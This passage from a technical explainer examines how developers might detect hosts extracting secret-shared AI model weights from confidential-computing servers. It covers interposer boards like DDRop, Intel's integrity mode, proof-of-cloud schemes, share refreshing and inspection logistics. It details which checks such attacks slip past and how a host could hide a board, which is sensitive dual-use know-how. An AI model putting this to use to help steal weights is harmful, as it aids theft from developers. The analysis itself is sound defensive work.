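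Some boards can be noticed because they slow the memory. The WireTap team had to run DDR4 memory at 1,333 million transfers per second, according to Keysight, while the memory in the 2019 example runs at 2,400 million. A speed test inside the approved program might have detected the WireTap board, but DDRop works at full speed.

Measuring the wiring may offer a better check. *ChipletQuake* (2025) describes sensors inside a chip that estimate electrical impedance, which changes when someone alters the nearby circuits. The researchers tested whether sensors in one part of a programmable chip could detect different circuits or small malicious circuits in a neighbouring part, and changes to the connections between the parts. Those connections run through a layer that chipmakers also call an interposer, but it is inside the chip's package, unlike the boards placed between processor and memory.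 The same sensors might not detect a DDRop board, which is much further away.

### Intel's cryptographic integrity mode

TDX's stricter memory mode can make some tampering cause a visible crash. According to Intel, the processor calculates a check value for each block of memory from the encrypted data, a number that depends on the block's address and encryption key, a few bits that include an ownership mark, and a separate secret key. Data therefore fails the check if an attacker has altered it, moved it from another address or taken it from another virtual machine.

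When that happens, the processor returns a fixed pattern instead of the data and marks the block as faulty. If Intel's own TDX software then reads the faulty block, the processor shuts down the mode that every TDX virtual machine depends on. The model stops answering, and the developer notices the outage.

An old block replayed with its old check value passes the check, because the address and the keys have not changed. Intel rates the mode's protection against physical attacks as partial for secrecy and integrity, and absent for replayed data. Dropping a write has the same effect as a replay, so DDRop can still forge a measurement in this mode.

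The main benefit for a developer is still that a host using DDRop has to request the file key again, and the developer can see that request. An attack that targets only secrecy is still possible, because the check value doesn't stop anyone from watching encrypted data on its way to memory.

Intel offers the mode on its fifth-generation Xeon processors and on Xeon 6 models with performance cores. It takes up no extra memory or bandwidth, because the check values replace part of the error-correcting codes. This makes the memory less reliable, and ordinary faults may cause more crashes. Such a crash would look to the developer much like one caused by an attacker.

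### Proof of cloud

Proof of cloud, which ties an attestation to a known data centre, exists in several versions.

The simplest way to make an extraction more likely to be noticed is to check attestations against a list of known machines. Each Intel attestation comes with a certificate that identifies the processor, and Google now lets anyone look up that identifier in a public registry of its own TDX machines, according to Flashbots.

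Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, lets any owner vouch for a machine. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the owner records the permanent identities of the machine's processors and signs a statement that it owns the machine, which also has a resettable identity. The attestation includes the resettable identity, so the developer can check it against the owner's statement. If the owner sells the machine, a factory reset creates a new identity and the old statement no longer applies. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reported in 2026 that Intel had not yet released the tools and that AMD had no equivalent.

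*Proof of Cloud* describes a stricter method, Data Center Execution Assurance, which uses a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip that records hashes of the software that starts the server:

1. As the server starts, the TPM records its firmware, its hypervisor and other software that the host controls.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only while those records match an approved state.
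3. The virtual machine includes a hash of the matching public key in its own attestation.
4. The developer sends a fresh random number to both the virtual machine and the TPM, then checks that the two replies belong together.

A machine in a workshop cannot use a signature from a server in the data centre, because the workshop machine's attestation would name a different key. This method can also record altered boot firmware, which ordinary attestations miss. However, the prototype is for Intel's TDX, while Fabricked and Mior attack AMD processors. AMD's design lacks the registers that the method uses to compare the two records.

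A separate alliance of blockchain companies sends people to inspect machines. zkVerify (2025), a member, reports that participants in its first ceremony verified five machines at two hosting companies, using random challenges and comparing hashes of their results. The alliance has also specified a version with TPMs and one with continuous monitoring, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that only the version with human witnesses was in operation. Visiting every processor would be impractical in a large network but manageable for three hosts with one server each.

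| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What it misses | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Google | Attacks by Google, or by software on the server | In use for TDX |
| Platform Ownership Endorsement | The machine's owner | Attacks by the owner, or by software on the server | Published design |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The data centre, through the TPM | Attacks by the data centre's owner | Prototype |
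| Human witnesses | The people who visited | Anything that happens after the visit | Five machines in the first ceremony |

All four schemes rely on some party not to attack the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* trusts the data centre because the harm to its reputation from an attack would outweigh any gain. If host B owns the data centre, the developer is therefore relying on host B's honesty.

An extraction is more likely to be noticed if host B rents space from a landlord with no interest in the model. Host B then needs help from the landlord's staff, or has to get a board past the guards and cameras. The developer also knows who the landlord is and can question them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls interposer attacks in such buildings "loud" because they involve a chain of people, any of whom might talk.

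A government could still order the landlord to cooperate and forbid it to tell anyone. According to the same post, the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records rather than the installation of a board, but they come with a gag order, which shows that a landlord cannot always report what it has done.

### Outside records of restarts

The developer already has a record of every restart that requires a key. It can also record outages, because in an additive scheme the model cannot answer while any host is missing. The other hosts notice the outage too, though colluding hosts could delete or falsify their records.

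An outage lasting hours might deserve more suspicion than one lasting minutes, but the length of an outage is weak evidence. A host can install a DDRop board in a few minutes, which may be less time than it takes to start the server and load the share.

Boards normally go in while the server is off, so the best time to inspect the server is just before it restarts. The developer could require an outsider to attend both of host A's planned restarts each year, check the memory sockets and watch someone close the case. This needs no new technology and only two visits per server each year. It would stop host A from installing a board unnoticed during a planned restart, leaving unexpected restarts as the main opportunity. It would not expose a software attack or a stolen attestation key.

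### Changing the shares regularly

Re-randomising the shares prevents copies taken in different periods from being combined to recover the weights, but it creates no evidence of copying. In the earlier example, the developer replaced the shares 17, 68 and 57 with 30, 5 and 7. To do this, it can pick three random numbers that add up to zero modulo 100, here 13, 37 and 50, and have each host add its number to its share.

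A host that copied its share before its partners were ready has to extract it again. The extra extraction raises the chance of detection in the deterrence formula only if it can leave a trace.

The method fails if host A can read the random number used for the refresh. With a copy of its old share, 17, and the random number, 13, it can calculate that its new share is 30. A single copy of the whole share therefore stays useful for as long as host A can read each new random number.

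A refresh needs one random number per weight, so sending them all to host A would take another 8 TB for a trillion-weight model. The developer could instead send a 32-byte seed and have the enclave generate the numbers from it, but then host A would have to steal only 32 bytes per refresh. After each refresh, the enclave has to erase the seed and the private key that decrypted it, as with the file key. The developer also has to destroy the old file key.

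The speeds in this table are assumptions, chosen to show the scale of the work for each host:

| Step | Assumed speed | 56 GB share | 8 TB share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the random numbers from the developer | 1.25 GB/s | 45 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| Or generate them from a seed | 10 GB/s | 6 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Encrypt the new share and save it to disk | 5 GB/s | 11 seconds | 27 minutes |

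A monthly refresh looks practical even at 8 TB, but the hosts must all switch to their new shares at the same moment. If hosts A and B use their new shares while C still uses its old one, the shares add up to 30 + 5 + 57 = 92, and the model produces nonsense. Replicated sharing doubles the work, because each host holds two pieces and both holders of a piece must change it in the same way.

Refreshing works best after a temporary weakness. If a firmware update closes a flaw, refreshing immediately afterwards makes copies from before the update useless, unless all three hosts had already made copies.

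### False alarms and dishonest inspectors

Ordinary repairs also trigger every measure that detects restarts, open cases or changed identities. Flashbots notes that maintenance can give a machine a new identity under Intel's endorsement scheme, so an honest host may need a new endorsement.

Suppose each of the three hosts has four unplanned restarts a year for innocent reasons, and there is a 3% chance each year of a restart that involves a theft. The developer would then see about 400 innocent restarts for every one involving a theft. If an inspection caught 90% of thefts but wrongly flagged 2% of innocent restarts, only about one in ten flagged restarts would involve a theft. If each host had six servers that each restarted this often, and the chance of theft stayed the same, that share would fall below 2%. A developer that penalized hosts for every flagged restart would therefore mostly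 penalize honest ones.

Inspectors also create a risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that someone could plant their board while the hardware is in transit, and they list technicians and contractors among the people who could install it. An inspector has the same access. The board alone would not be enough for DDRop, which also requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, but an accomplice at the host could provide that.

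An inspector who visits all three hosts is especially dangerous because they could help collect every share. The developer should therefore send different people to different hosts, in pairs, and let the host film them. The films would also be useful evidence if a board were found in a host's server and the host claimed that an inspector had put it there.

The parties also have to agree in advance on who investigates. The developer has an interest in finding a culprit, and the other hosts may be colluding. Intel and AMD treat these physical attacks as out of scope, so neither has promised to examine a suspect server. A contract could name an independent laboratory, require the host to keep replaced parts, and specify who may shut the server down. Without such terms, host A could throw away a memory module the day it was replaced without breaking any rule.

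### A week with one unexpected restart

Suppose host B runs a 56 GB share on a registered Intel processor with cryptographic integrity switched on. An inspector visited last autumn, listed the serial numbers of the memory modules and sealed the case. Nobody from outside attended the planned restart in January. One week in March goes as follows:

| Day | Event | Who has a record |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | The model answers normally | The developer |
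| Tuesday, 02:14 | Host B's server stops answering | The developer and the other hosts |
| Tuesday, 02:51 | The server passes attestation and receives its file key | The developer |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Host B reports that it broke the seal to replace a faulty memory module | Only host B |
| Thursday | An inspector arrives unannounced, shuts the server down and finds no board | The inspector and the developer |
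| Friday | A laboratory confirms that the old module is faulty and on the autumn list | The laboratory |
| Saturday | All three hosts refresh their shares | The developer |

The repair was probably genuine, since the faulty module had been in the server since autumn. The developer recorded no restart between Tuesday and Thursday, so a board installed on Tuesday should still have been there when the inspector opened the case. The inspector found none, so host B probably didn't fit one that night.

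But host B could have fitted a board in January and removed it on Tuesday. A genuine memory fault would have given it a reason to open the case, and 37 minutes is long enough to fix the fault and remove the board. The seal might once have shown whether someone opened the case in January, but host B had a legitimate reason to break it.

Tuesday's attestation shows that the registered chip was running the approved program, unless host B had already stolen the chip's attestation key. With that key, host B could also have answered queries from another machine while the server was off, so the gap in the restart records would prove nothing. The boot firmware matched the approved version on Thursday, but host B had had two days to restore it. By shutting down the server, the inspector erased any traces left in memory.

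Saturday's refresh limits the damage if host B did copy its share, but not if the other two hosts had already made copies too.

Based on these findings, the developer could not impose a penalty, and host B, if honest, could not prove that it had taken nothing. A witness at the January restart could have reported whether the server contained a board, but not whether host B had attacked the server through software.
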